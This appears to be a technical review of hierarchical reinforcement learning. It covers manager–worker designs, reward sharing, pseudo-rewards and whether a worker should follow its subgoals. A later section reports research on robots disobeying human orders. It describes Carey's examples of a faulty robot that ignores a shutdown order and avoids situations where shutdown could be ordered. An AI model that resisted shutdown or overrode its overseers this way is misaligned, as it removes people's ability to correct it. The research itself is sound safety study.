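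Option-critic, which Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Doina Precup introduced in *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016), trains the worker on the task reward. The manager picks an option, or sub-policy, which selects actions until a termination function stops it, and the manager then picks again. *Learning Abstract Options* (2018) explains that the method directly optimises the expected discounted task return.

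An option's policy learns much as a flat agent's does. Training makes an action more likely in proportion to the task return that follows it, given the state and the current option. The termination function needs a rule of its own. Let Q be the expected return from continuing with the current option, V the expected return from letting the manager choose afresh, and β the probability of stopping. The value of arriving in a state with the option still running is

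(1 − β) × Q + β × V

Increasing β changes this value at a rate of V − Q. If Q is 5 and V is 4.8, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.2 raises the value from 4.94 to 4.96, so training lengthens the option. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) likewise interprets this to mean that an option runs longer when it is worth more than the expected value of switching.

The task reward alone can produce some useful options and a recognisable division of labour. Klissarov and colleagues describe experiments in which Bacon and colleagues' agent adapted better than flat agents when the goal moved in a four-room layout. The learned termination function also identified bottlenecks, states such as doorways that many routes pass through.

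However, Vezhnevets and colleagues report that options trained this way tend to reach one of two trivial solutions. In one, a single option solves the whole task, leaving the manager nothing to decide. In the other, the manager switches options at every step, so each option amounts to a single action and the manager controls everything.

The formulas help to explain both outcomes. One option can take over because every option can, in principle, produce any action in any state, and all of them learn from the same reward. If one becomes slightly better than the rest, the manager picks it more often, so it gets more practice and its lead grows. Constant switching follows from the termination rule. If the manager always picks the best option, V equals the highest Q available, so the current option's Q can match V but never exceed it. Training therefore never pushes an option to last longer, and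 it pushes the option to end sooner whenever another looks even slightly better.

More training does not solve the problem. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) points out that options that learn only to increase the return tend to disappear in the long run, because an agent can solve any standard reinforcement learning problem optimally by choosing single actions. The task reward alone therefore does not favor keeping a hierarchy.

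The usual remedy is a deliberation cost, which Harb and colleagues developed in *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017). A new option must beat the current one by at least this cost. If Q is 4.8 and V is 5, the current option's advantage is −0.2 and training shortens the option. Adding a deliberation cost of 0.3 raises the advantage to 0.1, so training lengthens the option instead. But the designer has to choose the cost for each environment, and a very high cost discourages switching so much that one option may run for the whole episode, which is the other trivial solution. Klissarov and colleagues still list the problem as open.

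A similar problem can arise when the manager sends the worker a goal vector and learns through the worker's gradients. Vezhnevets and colleagues expected goals trained this way to lose their meaning, and Marzi and colleagues thought training their hierarchy as a single network would most likely make its goals collapse. Li and colleagues add that joint training on the task reward works poorly when that reward is rare, because low-level skills need frequent feedback.

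All of this is evidence against removing the goal reward. It is much weaker evidence against adding the task reward while keeping the goal reward, because the goal reward still ties each message to an outcome.

### Paying the worker through the manager's estimates

Li and colleagues found a way to share the task reward that also gives frequent feedback when the reward itself is rare. In their system, HAAR, the manager picks one of six skills and the worker carries it out for k steps. At the end of the interval, the system computes the manager's advantage:

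A = task reward in the interval + γ × value of the new state − value of the old state

The values are the manager's estimates of future return. Each of the worker's k steps receives a reward of A/k, where A is the advantage. Suppose the agent collects no task reward during a ten-step interval but moves from a state with value 4 to one with value 5. With a discount of 0.99, the advantage is 0 + 0.99 × 5 − 4 = 0.95, so each step receives 0.095. Each step would receive −0.004 if the value stayed at 4, and −0.103 if it fell to 3.

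The worker can therefore earn reward long before the agent reaches its target, as long as the manager has learned which states are promising. This could help in Ant Push, where the correct first move, to the left, takes the ant further from its target. Once the manager has learned that this detour leads to the target, its value estimate rises as the ant moves left, and the worker is rewarded for that movement.

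Li and colleagues proved that a worker that raises its own return under this scheme also raises the return of the whole system. Suppose the manager stays fixed while the worker changes. The argument runs as follows:

1. Compute the advantage of each interval under the new worker, using the state values that were correct for the old one.
2. Discount these advantages and add them up. The value at the end of each interval cancels against the value at the start of the next, leaving the new worker's task return minus the value of the starting state.
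3. The value of the starting state is the return that the old pair expected. On average, therefore, the sum of the advantages equals the gain in the system's return.
4. The worker's own return is made of the same advantages, paid out in k equal parts. With k = 10 and a discount of 0.99, the parts from one interval are together worth 0.956 of its advantage. This factor is a positive constant, so a worker that increases its own return also increases the sum in step 3, provided that both levels discount later intervals alike.

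An example with two intervals shows the cancellation. Suppose the old values were 4 at the start and 5 after the first interval, and the new worker earns 0 in the first interval and 6 in the second, after which the episode ends. The advantages are 0.99 × 5 − 4 = 0.95 and 6 − 5 = 1, and their discounted sum is 0.95 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.94. The new return is 0.99 × 6 = 5.94, which also exceeds the old pair's expected return of 4 by 1.94.

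The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Each level's training algorithm reliably improves that level's own objective.
- The two levels take turns, with one fixed while the other learns.
- Both discount factors are close to 1 and k is not very large.

In practice, Li and colleagues updated both levels from the same batch of experience, which they found was about twice as fast and performed no worse in the end.

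The experiments fit the assumption about discounting only loosely. Both discount factors were 0.99, but the manager applies its factor once per interval and the worker at every step. With intervals of k = 10 steps, the manager weights the next interval at 0.99 and the worker at about 0.90. In a maze task with a simulated swimmer, k never fell below 500, so the worker gave the next interval a weight of less than 0.01. This mismatch does no harm if the new worker's expected advantage is zero or better in every interval, because the weighted sum then cannot be negative. But if the worker gains in early intervals and loses in later ones, its own return can rise while the system's return falls. A worker discount factor of about 0.999 would make the weights match for k = 10.

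The worker's rewards also depend on the manager's value estimates, which are useless at the start of training. Li and colleagues therefore trained the skills beforehand with a separate method, so that the agent could explore well enough for the manager to learn which states are valuable. They also shortened the skills during training, from 100 steps to 10 in the ant tasks, because long skills speed up exploration while short ones give the manager finer control.

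The scheme also assigns credit poorly within an interval. All k steps receive the same reward, so a mistake in the middle of a successful interval is rewarded as much as the steps that made it succeed. The worker needs many intervals to learn which actions tend to go with high rewards.

Commands in HAAR also lose their fixed meaning. If the manager picks a skill that turns right when the way forward is to the left, the worker loses reward for turning right well. Training can then change what the skill does, and the manager has to learn the new effect. Li and colleagues limited this problem by hiding the walls and the target from the worker, so that it had only the manager's choice of skill to guide it. They argue that this also stops the system from using the same skill all the time, which is one of the trivial solutions found in option-critic.

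### Whether the manager still contributes

Hafner and colleagues make the main objection to all these designs. They point out that earlier systems had limited success with rare rewards and needed to give the worker task reward as well, which leaves the manager's contribution in doubt. A worker that observes the task and receives its reward can learn to solve it alone, so a good score does not show that the subgoals helped. The manager may be adding computation and complexity without improving performance.

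In the main version of Director, the worker earns only the goal reward because Hafner and colleagues wanted to show that the manager and worker succeed together. If such a worker completes a task with rare rewards, the manager's choice of subgoals must have contributed. Withholding the task reward makes the experiment easier to interpret, but that doesn't show that it makes the system better.

Defenders of mixing can cite Director itself. Its manager was already useful with a worker trained without the task reward, and Hafner and colleagues report that adding the task reward improved performance further. A worker can therefore benefit from the task reward even when its manager is useful. If the manager supplies long-range direction and the worker supplies detail, removing either contribution would lower the score without showing that the other was useless.

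Designers can also restrict the worker so that it could not plausibly succeed alone. The worker in FeUdal Networks discounts distant rewards heavily in most games, and the worker in HAAR cannot see the target. With these limits, success on a long task is better evidence that the manager contributed, even though the worker is also trained on the task reward.

Where the worker has no such limits, an experimenter can test the objection by training the same worker on the same task reward from the start without a manager. If that agent scores as well as the full system, Hafner and colleagues' suspicion is justified. Replacing the manager's subgoals with random ones after training and checking whether the score falls is a weaker test, because a worker used to sensible subgoals may do worse with random ones even if the sensible ones never helped it.

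## What the best policy under each objective can achieve

The choice of the worker's reward affects both how quickly a system learns and how well it can eventually perform. Even if every level trained until it could no longer improve its own reward, the system might still perform worse than it could. The size of this loss depends on which rewards the worker's objective leaves out and how precisely the manager's subgoals specify the outcome.

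### Recursive and hierarchical optimality

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2008) defines two standards for judging the result. Its MAXQ method splits a task into subtasks, which can have subtasks of their own. The programmer decides when each subtask ends and which actions or smaller subtasks it may use.

- A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest total reward of all the policies that fit the hierarchy.
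- A policy is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

A flat agent can sometimes outperform both recursively and hierarchically optimal policies, because the hierarchy may rule out the best behaviour. That loss comes from the programmer's choice of subtasks, so changing the worker's reward would not remove it. The worker's reward does affect the gap between recursive and hierarchical optimality.

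The best policy for a subtask depends partly on its pseudo-reward, a bonus or penalty that the designer attaches to each state in which the subtask can end. Dietterich usually set it to 0 for the end states the designer wanted and to a fixed penalty, such as −100, for the others. The pseudo-reward affects only training and does not count towards the system's score.

### The two-door example

Dietterich illustrates the gap with a robot in a room that has two doors. The robot must reach a goal in the next room, and each move gives a reward of -1. One subtask is to leave the first room, and the other is to get from there to the goal. Leaving by either door gives a pseudo-reward of 0.

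Suppose the near door is 2 steps away and 9 steps from the goal, while the far door is 4 steps away and 3 steps from the goal. A worker told only to leave the room takes the near door, so the whole trip takes 11 steps instead of the 7 it would take through the far door. More training would not shorten the trip, because each policy is already optimal for its subtask. There is no quicker way out of the room and no quicker way from the near door to the goal. The 11-step policy is therefore recursively optimal, but only the 7-step policy is hierarchically optimal.

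The loss can be much larger than four steps. Suppose the robot can also move back towards the first room, and the programmer lets the second subtask end when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the second room. From most squares in that room, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back through a door, leaves the first room again, and repeats this forever. Dietterich found such mistakes easy to make. The programmer can fix this one by counting the second subtask as successful only if the robot reaches the goal.

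### Reward during a subtask and reward after it

MAXQ's subtasks already receive the task reward, so the example is not an argument for giving it to the worker. Dietterich defines a subtask's reward as the original task reward plus the pseudo-reward, so the worker in the first room receives −1 for every step it takes there. It does not receive the reward that comes after it leaves. The task reward it does receive favors the wrong door, because leaving through the near door gives a total of −2 and leaving through the far one gives −4.

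Training a worker only on its goal reward, as HIRO does, leaves out both the task reward it earns on the way to a subgoal and the task reward the system earns later. In Ant Gather, where food and bombs lie along the route, adding the task reward up to the end of the subtask would make the worker prefer the better of two equally short routes. It would not help the worker choose between the doors, because they differ in what lies beyond them. If the worker's return stops at the door, no goal weight α will make it choose the far door, because the goal reward for leaving the room is no higher there and the task return is 2 lower.

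If the return continues past the door, the result depends on the discount factor. Suppose the goal reward is 1, given once when the worker leaves the room. With γ = 0.95, the far door raises the discounted task return by 2.59 and lowers the discounted goal reward by only 0.09, so the worker chooses it for any α below about 28. With γ = 0.5, the far door raises the task return by 0.015 and lowers the goal reward by 0.375, so the worker chooses it only if α is below about 0.04. A very short-sighted worker therefore behaves much like one whose return stops at the door.

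Three changes to the design would make the worker take the far door:

| Worker's reward | Return through near door | Return through far door | Steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward until it leaves the room | −2 | −4 | 11 |
| The same, plus a pseudo-reward for the cost still to come | −2 − 9 = −11 | −4 − 3 = −7 | 7 |
| Full task return | −11 | −7 | 7 |
| 1 for leaving by the door the manager names, here the far one | 0 | 1 | 7 |

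### A pseudo-reward for the cost still to come

With pseudo-rewards of −9 for the near door and −3 for the far one, the worker's own best choice is also the best choice for the whole task. Dietterich points out that this holds in general if the pseudo-rewards are right and the worker can use every basic action.

A rough guess at the pseudo-rewards can be enough. From the robot's starting square, the far door's pseudo-reward only has to be more than 2 higher than the near door's. From a square 1 step from the near door and 5 from the far one, the far door is still the right choice, since the whole trip takes 8 steps that way instead of 10, but the difference must now be more than 4. To choose pseudo-rewards that work from every square, the designer needs to know roughly how well the system would do from every state in which the subtask can end, which is a large part of the problem the system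 was supposed to solve.

The system can learn these values instead. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts with guessed values, solves the subtasks, uses the results to recalculate the value of each end state, and then solves the subtasks again. If both doors start with a value of 0, the first round sends the robot through the near door. The method then calculates values of −9 for the near door and −3 for the far door, so the second round sends the robot through the far door. Dean and Lin proved that their method converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but solving the subtasks repeatedly is not always faster than solving the original problem without a hierarchy.

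Samejima, Doya and Kawato (2003), in *Inter-module credit assignment in modular reinforcement learning*, passed such values back during learning. When one module finishes its part of a task and another takes over, the first receives a reward based on the value that the second assigns to the new state. HAAR, which rewards its worker according to the manager's value estimates, relies on a similar idea. Samejima and colleagues tested their scheme on an agent that had to catch four kinds of target in a fixed order. The agent earned 10 for catching the fourth and nothing for the other three, and it lost 0.01 with each move. A module that learned only from its own part of the task would therefore have received no reward for catching any of the first three. With values passed back, the system reached a near-optimal policy faster than a version that divided a single overall learning signal among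 the modules.

Accurate pseudo-rewards make a worker harder to reuse. If the goal moves and the near door becomes the better one, a worker trained with pseudo-rewards of −9 and −3 will keep making the detour until it learns new values. A worker trained with pseudo-rewards of 0 goes to the nearest door wherever the goal is, so it sometimes chooses the wrong door but doesn't need retraining.

Pseudo-rewards can also distort the manager's estimates. If the manager read the worker's −7 for the far door as 7 steps to leave the room and then added the 3 remaining steps, it would estimate the trip at 10 steps instead of 7. MAXQ avoids this by keeping two sets of estimates for each subtask, one with the pseudo-reward for the subtask's own choices and one without it for the levels above.

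### A worker trained on the full return

The designer can avoid guessing by training the worker on all the reward that follows, including reward that arrives after its subtask ends. Dietterich cites Parr's proof that an algorithm of this kind, HAMQ, converges to a hierarchically optimal policy. In HAMQ, the programmer writes an incomplete program for the agent, and the agent learns to make the remaining choices to maximise the reward for the whole task.

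The worker now needs to see whatever affects the later reward. Suppose the goal moves between episodes, so that half the time 9 steps remain after the near door and 3 after the far one, and half the time the reverse. A worker that cannot see the goal learns that 6 steps remain on average after either door. Its expected total is 8 steps through the near door and 10 through the far one, so it always takes the near door. A worker that could see the goal would choose the shorter route each time and average 6 steps in total. Including the later reward in the worker's objective therefore doesn't help here unless the worker can also see the goal.

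Extra observations can require more memory and slow learning when a system stores a separate value for every state. Dietterich's *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* tests this on a task in which a taxi on a 5 by 5 grid collects and delivers a passenger. The taxi's position, the passenger's position and the destination together give 500 states. Flat Q-learning must store 3,000 values, one for each of six actions in each state. MAXQ needs 14,000 if every subtask uses the full state, but 632 if each uses only the parts relevant to it. For example, a worker driving to a given place needs only the taxi's position and its target. On a noisy version of the task, MAXQ learned more slowly than flat Q-learning when its subtasks used the full state, and much faster when they used the reduced one.

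A driving worker trained on the full return would also have to estimate the reward from the rest of the trip, which depends on the passenger's location and destination. *A compact, hierarchical Q-function decomposition* (2012) identifies the same difficulty in ALisp, a language for writing incomplete programs. The part of the estimate that covers what happens after a subtask "will often depend on many variables", and the paper aims to avoid learning it while still allowing hierarchically optimal behaviour.

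In *Policy-contingent abstraction for robust robot control*, Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2012) accepted this loss when they built a controller for Pearl, a robot assistant in a nursing home near Pittsburgh. Some of the controller's subtasks could end in several ways, which is when recursive optimality can fall short. They judged the loss small compared with how much easier planning became when each subtask could ignore irrelevant details.

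The storage argument is weaker for neural networks, but reusing a worker is still a problem. A worker that has learned to choose doors for one kind of task may choose badly in another, even if it can still leave the room.

### A manager that names the door

Dietterich remarks that researchers had not noticed the problem because they had concentrated on subtasks with a single end state, where it does not arise. A designer can therefore avoid it by replacing "leave the room" with a separate subgoal for each door. A worker rewarded only at the far door gains nothing by using the near one. The manager, which receives the task reward, learns to choose the far door because that route takes 7 steps instead of 11. If the goal moves, the manager has to change its choice, but the worker's skills are still useful.

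The manager has to do the extra work of distinguishing the doors, trying each of them, and seeing enough of the task to learn which is better. The worker must also learn to reach every door the manager might set as a subgoal. Dietterich similarly recommends that a designer who is unsure about the pseudo-rewards for a subtask create a few copies of it with different pseudo-rewards and let the system learn which copy works best.

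A subgoal that specifies only a location may still not be specific enough. In *Hierarchies of Planning and Reinforcement Learning for Robot Navigation*, Wöhlke, Schmitt and van Hoof (2021) divided a floor plan into cells and rewarded the worker only for entering the cell that the manager chose. A car that enters a cell at the wrong angle may need extra manoeuvres to reach the next one, but the worker's reward does not penalise this. Wöhlke and colleagues note that the combined policy can fall short even with an optimised manager, because the worker is only recursively optimal. Their manager partly compensates by learning from experience which cell the robot is likely to end up in after each subgoal. On a parking task, where the vehicle could not move freely in every direction, their method worked markedly better than the other trainable planners they tested.

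Naming the door also gives the worker no reason to collect food or avoid bombs on the way there, as in Ant Gather.

### Guarantees for workers trained on subgoals alone

*Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Gu and colleagues, 2018) bounds how much return a system can lose when its manager acts only through subgoals. The loss is the largest difference, over all starting states, between the best return of an ideal manager that can order any behaviour for the next c steps and the best return possible through subgoals.

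In the simplest case, the manager sets a new subgoal at every step. Suppose that for every action in every state, some subgoal leads the worker to an action with nearly the same effect. "Nearly" means that the probability of any outcome differs by at most ε. Then

loss ≤ 2γ × R × ε / (1 − γ)²

where R is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step. If subgoals can reproduce the effect of every action exactly, ε is 0 and nothing is lost, even though the worker never receives the task reward.

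When the manager sets a subgoal every c steps, the bound simplifies to

loss ≤ 2γ × R × ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γᶜ))

ε limits a weighted average of the differences at each of the c steps. With γ = 0.99 and c = 10, the last step carries 91% of the weight, because the state reached then affects everything that follows. If R is 1 and ε is 0.01, the loss is at most about 21. If ε is 0.1, the limit is about 207, which is useless because returns range from −100 to 100, so the loss can't exceed 200 anyway.

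The bound can also be large when the actual loss is small, because ε has to cover every possible behaviour, including ones that no good policy would use. In the two-door example, a separate subgoal for each door removes the actual loss but does not make the bound small, because neither subgoal can reproduce a behaviour such as waiting in a corner.

Nachum and colleagues also showed how to learn a subgoal space that keeps the loss within such a bound. The worker's reward is still based on the distance to its subgoal, with two corrections that don't use the task reward. One depends on how common each state is in past experience, and the other on how likely the worker's policy is to reach that state. This is the strongest theoretical result in favour of withholding the task reward from the worker, but it assumes that both levels find their best policies and that the task reward depends only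 on the state.

Other guarantees concern whether learning settles down at all. Dietterich complained that the 1992 feudal algorithm did not converge to any well-defined optimal policy, partly because its managers could not see the full state. Carvalho, Melo and Santos (2023), in *Theoretical Remarks on Feudal Hierarchies and Reinforcement Learning*, proved convergence for a two-level version in which the manager does see it. Their worker's reward concerns only its current subgoal, without regard to the manager's longer plan. The argument has two steps:

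1. Small changes in the worker's policy produce only small changes in the results of the manager's orders. If the worker's policy settles down, the problem facing the manager therefore settles down too.
2. Q-learning still converges on a problem that changes in this way, provided that the manager keeps trying every subgoal in every state.

The proof covers a finite number of states and subgoals and assumes that each subgoal lasts for a random number of steps. AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024), a plain-language summary, describes the result as convergence to the correct solution at every level. For the manager, the correct solution is the best one given its worker. Carvalho and colleagues note that the manager would still converge if the worker settled on a suboptimal policy. In the two-door example, a manager whose only order is "leave the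 room" would correctly learn that the trip takes 11 steps.

Manenti and Iannelli (2025), in *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a manager and worker that learn at the same time and influence each other converge to an equilibrium in which neither can increase its own return by changing its policy alone. The proof requires the manager's updates to shrink faster than the worker's, so that the manager changes slowly enough for the worker to keep adapting. The theorem holds for any bounded worker reward, including a mixture of goal reward and task reward, so it is not evidence for either objective.

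In their formulation, the worker's return includes rewards from later subgoals as well as the current one. The worker can therefore solve the two-door problem without any task reward. Suppose it earns 1 for leaving the room and another 1 for its next subgoal, reaching the goal. With γ = 0.95, its return is 1.55 through the near door and 1.59 through the far one, so it takes the far door. This works only because the second subgoal is a good one. If the manager's later subgoals were poor, the worker would prepare for those instead.

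Manenti and Iannelli also trained such a system in a small grid world, where the manager chose individual tiles as subgoals. When the worker received only a goal reward, the system reached the same total reward as flat Q-learning, so withholding the task reward did not lower its final performance. Giving the worker some task reward as well made the system converge faster.

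## Whether a worker that sees the task reward still follows its subgoals

A worker trained on both rewards follows its subgoal only if following earns at least as much in total as departing. Once it has learned accurately what each choice leads to, it departs when

extra task return > α × goal return given up

Both returns use the worker's own discount factor. With α = 0, the worker departs for any gain in task return, however small.

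### When a detour pays

Suppose the subgoal is to move east, and each step east earns a goal reward of 1. An object worth a task reward of 1 lies off to the side, and fetching it takes four steps that earn no goal reward. Discounting hardly matters over so few steps, so the detour gains the worker 1 in task reward and loses it 4α in weighted goal reward. The worker makes the detour if α is below 0.25. If the object lay to the west and each of the four steps earned a goal reward of −1, the worker would lose 8α, and the threshold would fall to 0.125.

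FeUdal Networks penalises short detours less, because its goal reward averages over movements of one to ten steps, and a few steps to the side hardly change the direction of the longer movements. If its learned representation behaved like a map, a worker that turned north for four steps and then carried on east would lose about 2.6 in goal return instead of 4, which would raise the threshold for α to about 0.38. Vezhnevets and colleagues drew α uniformly between 0 and 1, so nearly four in ten of their training runs would have had a low enough α for this detour. They plotted the five best-scoring agents for each method, selecting them by score and not by how well they followed goals.

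A higher α makes the worker depart from its subgoals less often, but no finite value rules out every departure. If a departure gains 1 in task reward and loses only 0.01 in goal return, it increases the worker's total reward at any α below 100.

### Good orders and mistaken orders

The detour may be harmless, or the manager may have had a good reason to send the worker east. Suppose the object lies in deep water, and fetching it uses up air, causing a loss of 5 forty steps later. With a discount factor of 0.95, the usual one for the worker in FeUdal Networks, that loss counts as 5 × 0.95⁴⁰, or about 0.64, so the detour still raises the worker's task return by 0.36. The worker takes the detour if α is below about 0.09. With a discount factor of 0.99 for the manager, the same loss counts as about 3.3. The detour then lowers the manager's return by about 2.3, so the manager is right to forbid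 it.

Now suppose the manager is mistaken, and going straight east leads to the loss of 5. The detour avoids that loss and also collects the object. This is a gain of 1.64 at the worker's discount factor, and about 4.3 for the whole system at the manager's. The worker departs from the order only if α is below about 0.41, so with α at 0.5 it would follow the order and incur the loss, even though its own reward includes the task reward.

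| | Worker's discount factor 0.95 | Worker's discount factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Good order: the detour causes the later loss | Departs if α is below 0.09 | Never departs |
| Mistaken order: the detour avoids the later loss | Departs if α is below 0.41 | Departs if α is below 1.09 |

With a discount factor of 0.95, any α between 0.09 and 0.41 makes the worker follow the good order and depart from the mistaken one. With a discount factor of 0.99, any α up to 1.09 does the same. A designer therefore needs to choose α and the worker's discount factor together. A longer horizon helps the worker tell good orders from mistaken ones, but it also requires the worker to predict outcomes much further ahead, which the manager was supposed to do for it.

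There may also be no single goal weight that works for every order. If the object in the first case were worth 3, the worker would depart from the good order at any α below 0.59. An α high enough to prevent that would also make it follow the mistaken order in the second case.

All these thresholds hold only if the worker can see what causes the later loss. If it cannot, it values both detours at 1 and disobeys either order when α is below 0.25. It then ignores good orders as often as it corrects mistaken ones of the same kind.

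### Obedience to someone who makes mistakes

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies the same trade-off between a person and a robot. The two share a reward, which is a weighted sum of an action's features, but only the person knows the weights. In each round the person orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The robot has to infer the weights from these orders.

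The person usually orders a good action but sometimes makes a mistake. The probability of ordering an action is proportional to e^(value/β), where value is the action's value and β measures how error-prone the person is. Milli and colleagues mostly used β = 2 in their simulations, so a person choosing between actions worth 4 and 2 orders the better one 73% of the time.

They defined the robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage as the extra reward it can expect compared with always obeying. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so it can only gain by sometimes disobeying. They proved three main results about a robot that makes the best use of the orders it has seen:

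- Its expected reward is never lower than that of a robot that always obeys. Obeying is one of its options, so it disobeys only when another action has a higher expected reward.
- It should always obey only if the person never makes mistakes.
- As its estimate of the weights approaches the truth, it ends up obeying only the orders that are optimal. If 30% of a person's orders are mistakes, its obedience eventually falls to 70%.

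When a person makes more errors, the robot can gain more, but it takes longer to achieve that gain because the person's orders are less informative.

These results favor a worker that can depart from its subgoals, provided it has the right model of the aim. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots with the wrong set of features. Robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct set, but still eventually reached the largest possible advantage.

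The difference makes sense because this kind of robot can follow an order only if some set of weights would make the ordered action the best one. Suppose a person orders a longer route to avoid broken glass. If the robot's model includes only travel time, it must conclude either that the person likes long trips or that the order was a mistake. Extra features let the robot explain more orders. A worker with a short horizon is like a robot with a missing feature, since a loss forty steps away hardly affects its return.

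For this reason, Milli and colleagues recommended robots that err on the side of obedience. One way to build such a robot is to have it ignore its prior beliefs and use whichever weights make the orders so far most probable. It then follows the first order whenever some set of weights would justify it. Unlike the theoretically optimal robot, it also behaves the same way if its designer misjudges how error-prone the person is.

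The robot can use this early obedience to test whether its model is missing features. It obeys for the first few rounds, and in each round it also works out what it would have done if that order were the only one it had seen. If the model has the right features, this choice should nearly always match the order. If the two often differ, the model probably lacks a feature, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulations with a ten-round test, this improved the results of robots with missing features without reducing the eventual advantage of the other robots.

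Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replied that the guarantee fails when a programmer has made an error in the robot's reward. (In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a machine learns a person's aims from the person's behaviour.) In one example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability, a safe one is always worth 1, and the person knows which case holds. A sign error makes 10% of the robots value the risky action at 2 or 54, so they take it whatever the person orders. They therefore lose 50 in 5% of games, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No game can earn more than 2, so the average is negative whatever orders the person gives.

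Adding a shutdown order does not help if the faulty robot can ignore it. If the designer hard-codes the robot to obey that one order, the person can secure an average of 0.9. However, Carey also showed that a faulty robot may avoid situations where the person can give the order.

The ten-round test would not catch every error either. Carey described a robot that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. It appears to predict every order correctly, so it passes the test, but it always performs the bad action afterwards. Carey concluded that stopping a machine should depend on a small, separately verified module, not on the machine's own judgement of the order.

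Unlike these robots, a worker trained on the task reward experiences the reward and does not have to infer it from orders. But it can still have a wrong model of the aim if its horizon is short or its value estimates are poor. Milli and colleagues' simplified game also leaves out a harm that disobedience can cause in a hierarchy. In the game, rounds are independent and the person does not learn from what the robot does. A manager learns from the outcome of every subgoal, so a worker that disobeys now can make later orders worse.

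### How disobedience misleads the manager

Suppose the manager orders east, but the worker goes north and collects a reward. If the manager credits the reward to its order, it will raise its estimate of the value of ordering east. It may then order east in similar states where there is nothing to collect.

FeUdal Networks trains its manager differently. The change to the goal is

manager's advantage × gradient of cos(actual movement, goal)

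where the movement is the agent's change of state over the next ten steps. The rule does not check whether the worker moved that way because of the goal, so after the successful trip north the manager becomes more likely to order north in that state.

The opposite error is more harmful. If the manager correctly ordered east but the worker went north and did badly, the advantage is negative. The update then turns the goal away from north, which moves it from east toward south and makes a good order worse because the worker did not follow it.

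The rule relies on the agent's movements clustering around the goal, and Vezhnevets and colleagues expected training with the goal reward to cause this. *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly notes that, in an earlier manager-worker method, a statistical assumption used to train the manager becomes more accurate as the worker gets better at reaching its goals. With a mixed reward, training can also make the worker better at finding detours that increase its total reward, and the assumption then becomes less accurate wherever such detours exist.

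Some of this error corrects itself. The manager's advantage is the actual return minus the manager's estimate of the return from that state. Once that estimate includes the reward the worker usually collects on its own, collecting it no longer raises the advantage. The error is therefore likely to be worst while the worker's behaviour is still changing.

The bias-free link between goals and actions in FeUdal Networks does not prevent the problem, because the worker learns how to interpret the manager's input. In a hypothetical version, the manager sends (1, 0) for "east" and (0, 1) for "north". The worker scores each move by multiplying the message by a pair of learned numbers and adding the results. If the pair is (3, 0) for moving north and (0, 3) for moving east, the order "east" gives north a score of 3 and east a score of 0, so the worker goes north about 95% of the time. The order "north"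 sends it east equally often. The manager's orders strongly affect the worker's moves, but the worker usually makes the wrong move under both orders.

Dayan and Hinton's rule that managers learn only from obeyed orders would prevent both kinds of misplaced credit, but it discards experience. *SDRL* (2018) describes a less strict rule for a system in which a symbolic planner chooses the subtasks. The worker receives the task reward from the environment at ordinary steps and a large bonus for completing its subtask. The manager is credited with the task return from a subtask only if the worker's success rate on that subtask is above 0.9. Otherwise, the manager receives a large penalty.

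If a worker kept abandoning a subtask to collect other rewards, its success rate would fall and the manager would get no credit for those rewards. But the rule does not distinguish a subtask the worker cannot do from one it can do but abandons. The manager may therefore give up a useful subtask when it would be better to raise the worker's bonus for completing it.

*Feudal Graph Reinforcement Learning* points out a related problem, that good commands do not receive proper credit when workers choose the wrong actions. Marzi and colleagues trained their system with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that tries many versions of the policies' parameters and shifts toward those with the highest returns. It therefore does not need to assign credit to individual commands. They chose it partly because evolutionary algorithms are less likely to get stuck in poor solutions.

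### Giving the manager a share of the worker's return

Designers can also encourage the two levels to cooperate without giving the worker any task reward. Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, left the worker on its goal reward and changed what the manager maximises:

manager's objective = task return + λ × worker's goal return

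The weight λ sets the manager's penalty when the worker fails to reach a subgoal. With λ = 0, the manager learns only from the task reward, which does not distinguish a bad subgoal from a good one that the worker failed to reach.

In an invented example of the effect of λ, the goal reward is minus the distance to the subgoal, so a distant subgoal that the worker struggles to reach has a very negative goal return.

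| Subgoal | Task return | Worker's goal return | Manager's total, λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant | 10 | −200 | 10 | 8 | −190 |
| Moderate | 9 | −50 | 9 | 8.5 | −41 |
| Very close | 1 | −5 | 1 | 0.95 | −4 |

With λ = 0, the manager chooses the distant subgoal. With λ = 0.01, it gives up a little task return for a subgoal that the worker can reach more easily. With λ = 1, it chooses an easy but almost useless subgoal.

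Kreidieh and colleagues' method, CHER, feeds the manager's output directly into the worker's network during training and calculates how a small change to the subgoal would change the worker's expected goal return. It multiplies this gradient by a weight λ and adds it to the manager's usual update. The manager therefore learns both that the worker missed a subgoal and how to adjust that subgoal to make it more achievable.

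Vezhnevets and colleagues object that such gradients would make the goals meaningless. That objection is weaker here because the extra gradient comes from the goal reward, which is a fixed comparison between the subgoal and the result. The main risk is that the manager will set subgoals that are too easy for the worker.

Kreidieh and colleagues compared CHER with the same kind of hierarchy at λ = 0, using ten random seeds. They set λ separately for each environment:

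| Environment | λ | What the system had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ant Maze | 0.005 | Walk a simulated ant to a target in a U-shaped corridor |
| Ant Gather | 0.01 | Collect apples and avoid bombs, with eight of each |
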